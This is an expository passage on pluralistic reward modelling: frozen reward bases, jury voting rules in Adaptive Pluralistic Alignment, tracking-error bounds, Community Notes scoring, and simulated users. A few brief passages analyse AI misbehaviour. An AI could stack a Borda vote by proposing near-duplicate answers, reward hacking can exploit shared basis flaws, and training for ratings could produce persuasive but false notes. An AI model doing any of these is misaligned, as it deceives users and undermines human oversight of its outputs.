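Suppose Dina cares only about whether an answer admits uncertainty, but the basis still contains only brevity and plain wording. If two answers are equally long and equally plainly worded, their score difference is (0, 0), and the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, whatever her weights are.

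The more dangerous case is when the missing quality is correlated with one in the basis. Answers that admit uncertainty are often longer. If the candid answer is one point less brief in each of Dina's three pairs, every difference is (−1, 0), and the fit with the same penalty gives w ≈ (−0.88, 0). Her juror model now represents someone who likes long answers. Offered a short, candid answer and a long, evasive one, it gives the evasive answer a 71% chance. The model also predicts all three of her recorded choices correctly, so only new comparisons that separate candour from length would expose the mistake. (A later section covers tests for an inadequate basis.)

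None of these studies tested a basis on preferences collected years later, and the closest evidence comes from transfer between datasets. When Eldagla and colleagues applied the shared preferences learned from PRISM to Community Alignment, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 63.6% for the unadapted reward model and 70.5% for preferences learned from Community Alignment itself. The two datasets differ in both participants and prompts, so the result doesn't isolate a change in values. It also covers only the shared preferences, not every function in the basis. Still, it shows that fitting a reward model to one group's judgements can make it less accurate for another.

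Developers can't tell which concerns the basis covers by inspecting its individual functions, because those functions have no fixed meaning in RBD. For any invertible matrix R, the basis VR with weights R⁻¹w gives the same rewards as V with w, so training can produce different basis functions that represent the same preferences. Eldagla and colleagues instead compared the overall shared direction with concepts such as confidence and fluency, each defined by example texts from a language model, and found only weak matches. For repetition, texts from two different language models produced directions with opposite signs.

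To repair an inadequate basis, the developer has to collect comparisons that involve the new concern, preferably from many people, and retrain V. The old weight vectors then no longer apply, because the functions they weight may have changed. She can refit the old jurors only if she kept their original comparisons.

Barreto and colleagues suggest that handmade functions, such as ones for safety or factuality, should be easy to add. Adding one leaves the existing functions and weights intact. But every existing juror would start with a weight of zero on the new function, as though they were indifferent to it, until they had judged some pairs of answers that it scores differently.

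## Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment: replacing jurors in a sliding window

Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment (APA), the method that Freedman proposes, adds new jurors to the pool at each wave and removes those who joined longest ago. A frozen reward basis makes it easy to add jurors. If none were removed, though, then after ten yearly waves of equal size, nine in ten would represent people as they were in an earlier year.

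APA deals with keeping a jury current more directly than any method described so far, but little evidence supports it. Freedman tested the voting on simulated people whose values she set by hand. She also proved a limit on how far a jury can fall behind the population, but her experiment didn't replace jurors over successive waves.

### From drafts to a vote

The developer first learns a reward basis from a large set of comparisons that record who made each choice. This step takes the most resources, and she does it only once. An earlier version of Freedman's paper used LoRe's method to learn eight functions from 1,029 PRISM participants, but the revised version sets the basis by hand.

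When a user asks a question, the language model drafts a varied set of answers. Each juror model scores all the drafts, which gives a complete ranking, and a voting rule combines the jurors' rankings to select one answer.

In each later wave, the developer recruits new people, asks them a small selection of the original questions, and fits their weight vectors to the frozen basis. The fitting method, including the penalty on large weights, is the one used for Dina in the previous section. If 100 people make 20 comparisons each and the basis has six functions, a wave requires 2,000 comparisons and produces 600 weights.

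Voting on rankings gives each juror an equal vote, while adding up scores can give some jurors more influence than others. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes juries in general terms. Each juror model scores an answer, and the system maximises some "welfare function" of the scores. If that function is a simple sum, tripling all of a juror's weights triples her influence. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people who choose very consistently have large weights, so a sum would give them more influence. Freedman points out that multiplying a juror's weights by any positive number leaves her ranking unchanged, so the overall size of her weights doesn't affect her vote.

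Freedman also expects juries to resist reward hacking, because an answer that exploits a flaw in one juror model must still score well with the others. But every juror model is a weighted sum of the same few functions, so a jury protects against flaws specific to one person's weights, not flaws in the functions themselves. If the function for plain wording wrongly rewards repetition, every juror model that favors plain wording will rank repetitive answers too high. Eisenstein and colleagues' copies of one reward model also shared flaws.

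### Four ways to count thirty ballots

Freedman compares four voting rules, and they can pick different winners from the same ballots. Take a jury of 30 that has to choose between a short, a medium and a long answer:

| Jurors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Short | Medium | Long |
| 11 | Long | Medium | Short |
| 5 | Medium | Long | Short |
| 2 | Medium | Short | Long |

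Plurality counts only first choices, so the short answer wins with 12.

Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers each of its ballots to that juror's next remaining choice, until one answer is left. The medium answer has the fewest first choices, seven, so it is eliminated first. Five of its ballots go to the long answer and two to the short one, and the long answer wins 16 to 14. When answers tie for elimination, Freedman's version tries every possible order of elimination and counts any answer that wins in at least one as a winner. With ten answers and 30 jurors, such ties are likely to be common.

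The Borda count, which pooled RLHF roughly follows, gives an answer one point for every answer ranked below it on each ballot. The medium answer gets 37 points, the long one 27 and the short one 26, so the medium answer wins although it has the fewest first choices.

Copeland's rule compares the answers two at a time and elects the one with the best record. The medium answer beats the short one 18 to 12 and the long one 19 to 11, so it wins here too. An answer that beats every rival is called a Condorcet winner, and Copeland's rule always elects one if it exists.

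All of these results are legitimate. Plurality and instant runoff favour answers that some jurors like best, while Borda and Copeland favour answers that most jurors rank fairly high. Impossibility theorems in social choice theory show that no rule has every desirable property, so a developer has to decide which properties matter for her system.

### Near-duplicate answers

A language model that drafts ten answers will often write the same answer twice in different words. Under some rules, this changes the result.

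If we add a reworded copy of the short answer to the example, and seven of the short answer's twelve supporters rank the original first while five rank the copy first, the long answer now wins under plurality with 11 votes. Under instant runoff, the copy is eliminated first, its five ballots return to the original, and the count then continues as before.

Borda has the opposite weakness. If 16 of 30 jurors prefer answer A to answer B, A wins by 16 points to 14. If we add a slightly worse copy of B, which every juror ranks just below B, then B wins by 44 points to 32, because even the jurors who prefer A give B a point for beating its copy. Freedman argues that APA limits an AI system's control over the outcome, since the system can only propose answers. But under Borda, a system can make a position more likely to win by proposing it several times.

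Social-choice theorists call two options clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone cannot change the result, except that one clone may win in place of another. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) notes that instant runoff has this property but plurality and Borda do not. Copeland's rule also lacks it, though duplicating a rival position cannot make a Condorcet winner lose.

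The guarantee for instant runoff covers only exact clones. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) proves that it can fail when there are four or more options and even a tiny share of voters rank another option between two near-clones. In one example, 25 of 29 jurors rank answers A and B next to each other. A and B each start with eight first choices, C with seven and D with six. D is eliminated first, its supporters prefer A, and A wins. If B is removed, A starts with 14, D with eight and C with seven. C is then eliminated first, its ballots pass to D, and D beats A by 15 to 14. Removing A instead of B also makes D win.

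To see how often this happens, Delemazure examined 2,581 votes in which five people ranked four statements written by a language model, which is close to what an APA jury does. Exact clones appeared in 36.5% of the votes, compared with 17.3% of random rankings of the same size. Removing a clone never changed the result under instant runoff, and left it unchanged in 91% of cases under plurality and Borda. When only one of the five people had separated a pair, the result held in 85% of cases under instant runoff, 73% under plurality and 71% under Borda. Instant runoff therefore reduces the problem considerably but doesn't eliminate it. Deleting near-duplicates before the vote would help under any rule, but someone would have to decide which answers count as duplicates.

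### Simulated jurors from three centuries

Nobody can collect preferences from future populations, so Freedman tested APA on imagined past populations. Her basis is six concerns from a psychological questionnaire about moral foundations: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to their merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Each answer has a rating from −2 to 2 on every concern, and a juror's score for an answer is the weighted sum of its six ratings.

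Each simulated annotator is a list of six random weights, so no language model plays a person. Freedman chose the average weights by hand for two factions in each century. For example, traditionalists outnumber reformists in the 16th century, and progressives outnumber conservatives in the 21st. The earlier and more traditional groups give more weight to loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality, and less to equality. A language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote all the answers, and two fresh instances of it rated them. The two gave identical ratings 93% of the time, but their agreement can't reveal mistakes that both make.

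Each annotator compared 20 pairs of answers about topics such as blasphemy, divorce and obedience to parents. The simulation drew every choice from the Bradley-Terry formula, so the annotators sometimes picked the answer they liked less. Freedman then fitted a weight vector to each annotator's 20 choices and tested it on ten new answers to each of three other questions. Ranking agreement, the share of pairs that the fitted model put in the same order as the annotator's true weights, was 0.91 for the 16th century, 0.86 for the 20th and 0.90 for the 21st. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so a typical juror model put four to six pairs per question in the wrong order.

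These figures cannot be compared with the 60% to 70% accuracies for real people in the previous section, because the simulated annotators chose by exactly the formula the fitting method assumes and cared about nothing outside the basis. Freedman also compared the fitted models with the annotators' true weights, which contain no noise, whereas a test on real people has to use their noisy choices.

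For the voting test, she drew juries of 30 from each century and mixed juries with ten jurors from each century. She repeated each draw 200 times with new annotators. The table shows the most frequent winner on whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men, and its share of the 200 draws.

| Jury | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | Refuse (100%) | Refuse (100%) | Refuse (100%) | Refuse (100%) |
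| 20th century | Extend the vote (67%) | Extend the vote (81%) | Extend the vote (97%) | Extend the vote (94%) |
| 21st century | Identical rights (100%) | Identical rights (95%) | Identical rights (55%) | Identical rights (93%) |
| Mixed | Refuse (55%) | Refuse (67%) | Extend the vote (66%) | Extend the vote (66%) |

In the mixed jury, the choice of voting rule decided whether the system opposed women's rights or supported giving women the vote in orderly steps. The argument against was that heaven set man over woman, and the argument for was that women had earned a voice through their wartime work. As in the example with three answer lengths, the rules that depend on first choices favoured an answer with firm support from part of the jury, and the other two rules favoured a compromise.

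Across the three questions, all four rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of the nine single-century cases, but in only one of the three mixed cases. Freedman suggests that the voting rule may matter more when jurors come from diverse groups, but her figures make this less clear. She measured how similar the jurors' rankings were with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.08 to 0.09 in the 20th-century juries, hardly above the 0.01 to 0.06 in the mixed juries, yet all four rules had the same most frequent winner on every question for the 20th century. The two single-century cases where the winners differed both came from 21st-century juries, whose jurors' rankings were much more alike (0.40 to 0.50), and in both cases the competing answers took the same side. Three questions are too few to show what kind of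 diversity makes the rule matter.

A jury of 30 can also give unstable results. On a question about the definition of marriage, the mixed jury's most frequent winner under instant runoff won in only 41% of draws, so most juries drawn from the same population chose something else.

Freedman deliberately included near-duplicate answers, but they were a mild test. On women's rights, three answers expressed the same refusal. Two had identical ratings, and the third differed only in scoring one point higher on loyalty. Every juror who gave loyalty a positive weight therefore ranked the third above the other two, so those two could not take any of these jurors' first choices from it.

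The witchcraft results show a deeper problem with the simulation. Under all four rules, both the 20th-century juries and the mixed juries most often chose an answer in favour of the state trying and punishing accused witches. It is hard to believe that most people alive in the 20th century would have agreed. They differed from their ancestors partly in doubting that witches existed, and the simulation can't represent that doubt with six weights on moral concerns.

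Freedman acknowledges that she did not estimate the weights from historical data, and that the winner for a uniform group "largely follows by construction". She gave the 16th-century majority a strong concern for authority and purity, and its juries chose answers that appeal to those values. The experiment illustrates how the parts of APA fit together and provides some evidence that 20 noisy comparisons are enough to recover six weights under ideal conditions. It doesn't show that the method works for people whose values have really changed.

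### Dropping the oldest jurors

Freedman's sliding-window rule determines which jurors stay in the pool. At each wave, the developer recruits N new people at random, fits their weight vectors and adds them to the pool, then removes everyone who joined ω or more waves ago, where ω is the length of the window. With N = 100 and ω = 3, the pool settles at 300 jurors. A juror who joins at wave 1 votes in waves 1, 2 and 3, and leaves at wave 4. To simplify the analysis, Freedman assumes that the whole pool serves as the jury.

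Because each wave is a fresh sample, the window tracks the population's preferences whether individuals change their minds or new people replace them, and the developer doesn't need to know which has happened. But she doesn't get repeated answers from the same people, which would help her distinguish a change of mind from noise. Replacing a whole pool at once has the same drawback.

A longer window includes more jurors, but the added ones are older. To analyse this trade-off, Freedman needs a measure of how badly a jury matches a population.

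### Measuring the distance between two populations

Only the direction of a weight vector affects a juror's ranking, so Freedman scales each vector to length 1. If the basis functions are brevity and plain wording, someone who cares only about brevity has the vector (1, 0) and someone who cares only about plain wording has (0, 1). The straight-line distance between them is √2 ≈ 1.41. Two people with exactly opposite preferences are 2 apart, which is the maximum.

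A population is then a collection of points. The Wasserstein distance between two populations is the smallest average distance that the points in one would have to move to turn it into the other.

For instance, suppose 60% of users care only about brevity and 40% only about wording, and the split later becomes 50–50. The optimal plan moves a tenth of the users from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the distance is 0.1 × 1.41 ≈ 0.14. The distance would also be 0.14 if every user's vector instead turned by about eight degrees in the same direction. The measure doesn't distinguish a large change in a few users from a small change in all of them, although the two can affect votes quite differently.

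Freedman assumes that the population moves by at most δ between consecutive waves. With δ = 0.02, 1.4% of users could switch completely from brevity to wording at each wave.

### The bound on tracking error

The jury differs from the current population for three reasons, which Freedman separates by introducing two hypothetical groups. The first is the window population, the average of the true populations over the last ω waves. The second is an idealised jury of the same people as the real one, but with their true weight vectors instead of the fitted ones. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the real jury to the current population is at most the sum of the distances from the real jury to the idealised jury, from the idealised jury to the window population, and from the window population to the current population.

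The first step, from the real jury to the idealised one, comes from estimation error. One way to make it is to move each fitted vector û to the same person's true vector u. The distance is the smallest average movement over all ways of turning one jury into the other, so it is at most the average of ‖û − u‖ over all jurors.

The second step is sampling error, which arises because ωN people can't represent every kind of person in the window population exactly.

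The third is staleness. The newest jurors come from the current population. Those from one wave ago come from a population at most δ away, those from two waves ago at most 2δ, and so on. The average over the window is

(0 + δ + 2δ + … + (ω − 1)δ) / ω = (ω − 1)δ / 2,

which is the jurors' average age in waves multiplied by the drift per wave. Adding the three steps gives

tracking error ≤ average ‖û − u‖ + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ / 2.

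The staleness term is a worst case, in which opinion moves as far as it can at every wave and always in the same direction. If opinion swings one way and then back, the jury will lag behind it by less.

### How long a window, and how many answers

Choosing a window requires a formula for the sampling error. Freedman cites a result that for n random draws from a fixed population, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(K − 1)), where K is the number of basis functions. She expects the sliding-window jury to do equally well but doesn't prove it. With her six functions the exponent is about −1/5. The result leaves out a constant factor, which the following illustration sets to 1. With N = 100 and δ = 0.02, the two terms that depend on the window add up to

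(100ω)^(−1/5) + 0.01(ω − 1).

| Window, in waves | Jurors | Sampling error | Staleness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.398 | 0 | 0.398 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.320 | 0.020 | 0.340 |
| 6 | 600 | 0.278 | 0.050 | 0.328 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.251 | 0.090 | 0.341 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.219 | 0.190 | 0.409 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives

ω = (0.4 / (δ N^(1/5)))^(5/6) ≈ 5.6,

and of the whole numbers, 6 does best. Twice as much drift would shorten the best window to 3 waves, and a quarter as much would lengthen it to 18. With 1,000 recruits per wave instead of 100, the best window is 4, because the developer has less need of old jurors.

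Window length matters little between 4 and 8 waves, where the distance stays within 0.005 of its minimum. That minimum, 0.33, is still large, about what it would be if 23% of the jury had weight vectors at right angles to those of the people they should represent. Most of it is sampling error, which scales with the number of jurors to the power −1/5, so halving it takes 32 times as many jurors. The error falls this slowly because a small Wasserstein distance requires a juror close to every kind of person in the population. Estimating how a population would vote on one particular pair of answers is much easier, since four times as many jurors halve that error.

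The table leaves out estimation error because the window doesn't affect it. This error is averaged over jurors, so using 600 badly fitted juror models instead of 100 doesn't reduce it. It falls only when each juror makes more comparisons or more informative ones.

Freedman's ranking agreement gives a rough idea of the size of the estimation error. If the differences between answers pointed equally in all directions, a juror model that misordered 9% of pairs would be about 16 degrees off, a distance of 0.28, and one that misordered 14% would be about 25 degrees off, a distance of 0.44. Estimation error could therefore be as large as the sampling error of 600 jurors, even in a simulation where the model fits perfectly.

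This affects how a developer should divide comparisons among people. Suppose she can collect 2,000 comparisons per wave. If estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers per person, as it usually does in regression, switching from 100 people with 20 comparisons each to 50 people with 40 would reduce it from about 0.34 to 0.24. With a window of six, sampling error would rise only from 0.28 to 0.32.

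### What the bound leaves out

The bound assumes that every wave is a random sample of the current population. If recruitment always misses the same people, neither more jurors nor a better window will fix this. For example, if a tenth of users can't take part and their weight vectors are at right angles to everyone else's, the jury is permanently wrong by about 0.1 × 1.41 = 0.14, the same error as seven waves of drift at the rate in the table.

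The bound also applies only within the frozen basis. Freedman represents each person by the direction that best approximates that person's true preferences using the existing functions. If a new concern arises that no function covers, like Dina's about uncertainty, the measured distance can therefore stay small while the jury's choices suit users less and less. The same can happen within the basis if the questions are badly chosen. The penalty keeps a juror's weight on a concern near zero when none of the juror's comparisons involve it, so the developer has to ask about topics on which values may have changed. Freedman picked the topics by hand and leaves a principled method to future work.

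Choosing ω requires a value for δ, which a developer rarely knows. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, show how to choose a window without knowing or estimating the drift. Their algorithm starts with only the latest observation in the window. At each step, it compares the estimate from the latest r observations with the estimate from the latest 2r. If sampling error could explain the difference, the algorithm doubles the window and repeats the comparison. Otherwise the distribution has probably changed, and the algorithm stops at r. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the result is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee for any fixed window. After a sudden change, the algorithm also tends to exclude outdated evidence, and nobody has to specify when the change happened.

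In principle this could work for juries, since the theory allows the Wasserstein distance as a measure of difference. The constants are a practical obstacle, because the algorithm stops only when the two estimates differ by more than four times its limit on sampling error. If that limit were five percentage points, opinion could differ by nearly 20 points between the two windows before the algorithm reacted. A developer with a few hundred jurors would probably need a lower threshold, which the proof would not cover.

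Finally, a jury can be close to the population and still elect a different answer. In the earlier example with 30 ballots, the long answer won under instant runoff. If three of its eleven supporters come to like the medium answer slightly better, the long answer has eight first choices and the medium one has ten. The long answer is then eliminated first, and the medium one beats the short one 18 to 12. A tiny change in three people's weights could be enough to change the winner this way, and it would hardly affect the Wasserstein distance.

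Close votes need large juries even when preferences don't drift. *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* (2015) shows that under plurality, the number of sampled votes needed to identify the winner reliably grows with the inverse square of the margin of victory, so halving the margin quadruples the votes needed. If 55% of a population prefers one of two answers, a random jury of 30 picks the other about 29% of the time, and a jury of 600 less than 1% of the time. The number of candidates doesn't matter for plurality, but the bounds proved for Copeland and instant runoff grow with it, much more steeply for instant runoff.

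Extra jurors don't help if their preferences are out of date. If support for short answers has risen by two points per wave and has just reached 52%, the average across a six-wave window (52, 50, 48, 46, 44 and 42) is only 47%, so a jury of 600 will usually reject what most users now want. An operator can check for this by counting the newest wave's ballots separately. If those ballots favor a different answer from the full jury's, drift may have already reversed the result, though with only 100 ballots the difference could be chance.

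## Community Notes: refitting every rater model on new ratings

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X, ranks short notes that add context to misleading posts. Unlike APA, it has run for years, and it models about a million individual raters and refits every rater's model as new ratings arrive. It can score a note only after people have rated it, so it is not a reward model.

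Contributors write the notes, and other contributors rate them "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". The programme began in 2021 as Birdwatch, and at first a simple majority decided which notes appeared. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the platform replaced majority rule on 28 February 2022 with a "bridging" rule, which favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree.

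### Why nine votes out of ten can lose

The system codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts rater u's rating of note n as

r(u, n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n).

The constant μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and the rater intercept i(u) is that rater's own leniency. The factors f(u) and f(n) place the rater and the note on one scale, so their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero. The scale's meaning isn't set in advance; the model learns the scale from which raters agree with each other. The note intercept i(n) is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for leniency and viewpoint. This method is called matrix factorisation because it approximates a huge, mostly empty table of raters and notes with a few numbers for each row and column.

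Suppose that μ is 0.2 and a note has an intercept of 0.3 and a factor of 0.625. For a rater with an intercept of 0 and a factor of 0.8, the prediction is

0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1.0.

For an equally lenient rater at −0.8, the predicted rating is 0. These values fit a note that nine raters at 0.8 found helpful and one rater at −0.8 did not. A second note has only eight helpful ratings out of ten, but they came from four of the five raters on each side. Its factor is 0 and its intercept is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

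According to *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), X's basic rule is to show a note if its intercept is at least 0.4 and label it "not helpful" if the intercept is below −0.05. X therefore shows the second note but not the more popular one. When the two sides are equally far from zero, the intercept gives each side half the weight, however many raters each has. Post-stratification would do the same for groups defined in advance.

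The fit also penalises large intercepts and factors. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million public ratings with the penalties in X's code, which are 0.15 on each squared intercept and 0.03 on each squared factor. The heavier penalty on intercepts makes the model attribute ratings to viewpoint where it can. In the example, this penalty lowers the two note intercepts only slightly, to 0.29 and 0.59. X's full system has further requirements, including a limit of 0.5 on the size of a note's factor, and runs extra models for particular topics and groups of raters.

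### What carries over from one fit to the next

According to X's documentation page *Open-source code*, X runs two programs, "prescoring" and "final scoring", as often as possible on the newest data. Reproducing the results exactly requires running prescoring on data an hour older than the data for final scoring, so the delay is far shorter than the months or years between survey waves. X publishes the code and the ratings. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the code and got the same status as X for 99.7% of notes.

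Each refit includes old ratings as well as new ones. When Alimohammadi and colleagues reconstructed the model's history week by week, they fitted each week's model to every rating up to that date. The formula contains no dates, so old ratings count as much as new ones, however often the model is refitted. Suppose Ana gave 200 ratings typical of someone at 0.6 on the model's viewpoint scale, then changed her views and gave 50 typical of someone at −0.6. If the notes were equally polarised, the fit would put her at about 0.36, still on her old side. When she now rates a note from her new side as helpful, the model counts this as support from an opponent.

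Raters who leave cause less trouble than they would in a jury, where a juror model's votes can still be counted after the person has left. In Community Notes, only people who rate a note contribute ratings to its score, so someone who stopped in 2023 does not directly affect the score of a note written today. The disadvantage is that the most active people decide most cases. Andreou and Sirivianos measured a Gini coefficient of 0.718 for ratings per rater, where 0 would mean everyone rated equally often and a value near 1 would mean one person did nearly all the rating.

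New contributors need an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). These conditions favour established users, so the pool's membership is itself biased. An X representative told Canadian parliamentarians that the company admits new contributors every week through a randomised process (openparliament.ca). They start by rating notes, and the ordinary refit estimates their intercepts and factors along with everyone else's. Andreou and Sirivianos included raters once they had ten ratings.

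### Rewarding raters who agree with the result

In September 2022 the platform began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched the notes' eventual status. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. Generally, only ratings made before a note's first verdict count towards this score, although later ratings still affect the note.

Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that the scores encourage people to guess the outcome instead of giving their own view. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side of the scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active before and after, the correlation between their ratings and the model's estimate of how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The average squared error in predicting the next week's ratings rose by 76%. The cause is uncertain because the platform expanded the programme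 and relaxed its definition of "helpful" at around the same time.

They propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable from their estimated position, even if they often disagree with the result. In tests on later data, this reduced the average size of the model's errors by 5.7%. But someone who has changed her mind becomes less predictable from her old position, so she could lose influence when her new ratings matter most.

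### How long a published note lasts

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) followed 437,396 notes and found that 30.2% of those displayed later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Displaying a note sharply increased the number of ratings it received and changed how favourable they were, and these effects differed between groups of raters. Much of the instability may therefore come from a change in who rates a note rather than from raters changing their minds.

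X tries to prevent these reversals by waiting at least 30 minutes before displaying any note. If a separate model predicts that a note will lose its status, X can hold it back for up to 180 minutes while more ratings arrive. The model bases this prediction on how ratings divide across the factor, whether they came in bursts, and how people rated other notes on the same post. The final decision still comes from matrix factorisation.

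Bursts can be a sign of coordination. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that lost its helpful status about a day after a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate it unhelpful. Tow Center researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another. Almost a third of displayed notes lose their status anyway, so one case can't show that the campaign worked. X also looks for cliques of accounts that rate the same notes together, according to *Gaming Consensus* (2026). *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations without real raters that the basic algorithm suppressed many helpful notes and was highly sensitive to biased raters.

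Andreou and Sirivianos report that only 10.85% of notes worldwide, and 7.76% of notes in Greek, are published. When they held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, which suggests that the low Greek rate is due more to a shortage of raters than to a lack of agreement.

Publication is also slow compared with the refits. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) gives a median of more than 15 hours from a misleading post to a helpful note. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 10% of the popular false claims that ISD sampled received a visible note. Fortune (2025) reported that notes took an average of 14 days to go live, down from over 100 days in 2022. A few very late notes can raise an average sharply, which may explain much of the difference. Refitting more often won't help a note with fewer than five ratings, the minimum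 for a helpful label.

### New lines of disagreement

A refitted model, unlike a frozen reward basis, can pick up a new line of disagreement if it has enough factors to represent it. X uses a single factor to avoid overfitting and expects to add more as the data grow. When Andreou and Sirivianos used two, the first separated left from right, and the second seemed to reflect trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. The second factor improved predictions of held-out ratings, but a third added little.

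They then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically. X had published 71.5% of those nearest to neutral on the second factor, but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. The notes furthest from neutral had low intercepts in both the one-factor and the two-factor fit, so adding a factor would not be enough to get them published, and some may just be less helpful. But the one-factor model doesn't capture the fact that a distinct group of raters supports them.

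With one factor, the model mostly captures whichever division among raters explains the most ratings. If trust in institutions came to divide raters more than party politics does, the factor values would gradually change meaning, and the operator would get no error message.

### Comparing a rater's numbers over time

Reversing the sign of every factor leaves every product f(u) × f(n), and therefore every predicted rating, unchanged. A rater at 0.6 on Monday could be at −0.6 on Tuesday even if her views stayed the same. With two factors, rotating all the raters and notes by the same angle also leaves the predictions unchanged, so Ana could move from (0.6, 0) to (0, 0.6). The penalties depend only on distance from zero, so they don't prevent either change.

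X's code therefore makes the majority side negative in every fit, and by 2025 it also started the fitting from a designated group of raters to keep the signs stable. The majority convention could fail if the two sides were nearly equal and the majority shifted from one to the other. Andreou and Sirivianos instead rotate their results so that the first factor is always the largest source of disagreement. This makes separate fits easier to compare, but the two factors would swap places if the second overtook the first. Resampling the notes moved their first axis by only about 0.14 degrees, but all the samples came from one snapshot, so this doesn't show how stable the axis is over time.

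A standard solution is Procrustes alignment. It takes the raters who appear in both fits and finds the rotation or reflection R that brings their new positions closest to their old ones, by minimising

Σ ‖f_new(u) R − f_old(u)‖².

With one factor, the only choice is whether to reverse the signs. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe had factors of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4 before the refit and −0.5, −0.1 and 0.5 after it. The products of their old and new factors sum to −0.30 − 0.02 − 0.20 = −0.52, which is negative, so the new signs need reversing. Ana's factor has then moved from 0.6 to 0.5, a change of 0.1 rather than the 1.1 difference between the raw values.

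Alignment can hide a change that all the raters share, because it treats a common rotation as an artifact of fitting. A shared change in leniency can be hidden too. If everyone starts to rate 0.1 higher, the ratings look the same as if new notes had become 0.1 more helpful. Each rater has only one intercept for both old and new ratings, so the model will mostly attribute the increase to the notes. A frozen basis avoids both ambiguities. It computes an answer's scores from the text, so the same weights always mean the same thing, and any change in users' tastes that the basis covers must appear in their weights.

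### Training AI systems to write notes

An AI system that learns to write notes needs a score for each draft before anyone has rated it, which matrix factorisation alone can't supply. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). A reward model would learn from past ratings to predict how various types of people would rate a draft. The system would combine these predictions into an expected note intercept, and training would reward the language model for raising it. The predicted raters would act as a jury, with the note intercept in place of a voting rule. In the earlier example, a draft with predicted ratings of 1 from one side and 0 from the other would score 0.3, while one with 0.8 from both sides would score 0.6.

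Li and colleagues, three of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose RLCF but don't test it. Their main safeguard is that only humans would rate the submitted notes and so decide which ones appear. The reward model would still need retraining as raters change, or the language model would keep writing notes to suit earlier raters. But current human raters would have to approve every note before the public saw it, whereas an ordinary chatbot's answer goes straight to the user.

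Li and colleagues warn that training AI to earn high helpfulness ratings could produce notes that are persuasive but false, since human raters can be fooled. They suggest having AI systems argue for and against a note to help raters find its flaws. They would also reward novelty, because notes could otherwise converge on the same bland style. Human writers may lose interest, and too many AI notes could overwhelm the raters. To reduce the number of notes to rate, Li and colleagues suggest grouping near-identical ones and showing raters only a small, varied selection. They also want platforms to verify that each account belongs to a different person and to limit any one account's influence.

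X has since deployed AI note writers, though the interface for submitting notes does not depend on RLCF. BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts* reported on the pilot, in which bots have to earn the ability to write notes and can lose it. Enrolled developers can use the interface to search for eligible posts and submit notes automatically. X later introduced Collaborative Notes, where an AI system drafts a note on request and contributors improve it by rating it and making suggestions.

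The supply of human judgement now limits this system. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an evaluation of seven months of data, most notes remain in "needs more ratings" because volunteers can't keep up with the number submitted. Some of these notes have plenty of ratings but are blocked for other reasons. Even before the pilot, one bot-like account that flagged cryptocurrency scams had submitted more than 43,000 notes. Fortune reported that only 3.1% of them went live.

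## PRISM-X and simulated users as stand-ins for people

A juror pool can run short of people, just as Community Notes runs short of raters. Members leave, new kinds of user arrive before anyone has interviewed them, and every wave of interviews costs money. A simulated user is a program that answers in place of a person, usually a language model instructed to play that person. It could fill a gap in the pool within minutes.

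Developers mainly build simulated users by describing a person's demographics in the prompt, adding the person's own statements or past judgements, or training the model on many people's records and answers. If someone leaves the pool, the developer still has their record. If nobody from a group has ever joined, the developer has only demographics to use. Demographic prompts are the least accurate of these methods, so simulation works worst for the groups that most need to be added to the pool.

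### The same people two years later

Kirk and colleagues report that 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned for PRISM-X in September 2025. In 2023, each had written a few sentences about how an AI system should behave. When they saw their own text again, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though 46.8% edited it. The average edit changed 121 characters, about one sentence. Of the themes the researchers extracted from the statements, only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

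Over the same period, the share of these people who used language models every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. Their stated preferences changed little despite this added experience, which is good news for a developer who can't afford yearly interviews. But people readily agree with their own words, and a general statement can stay true while the judgements behind it change. Someone may want "concise answers" in both years but mean 50 words in 2023 and 200 in 2025. Participants judged new conversations in 2025, not the answers they had rated in 2023, so the study can't show whether they would still make the same choices.

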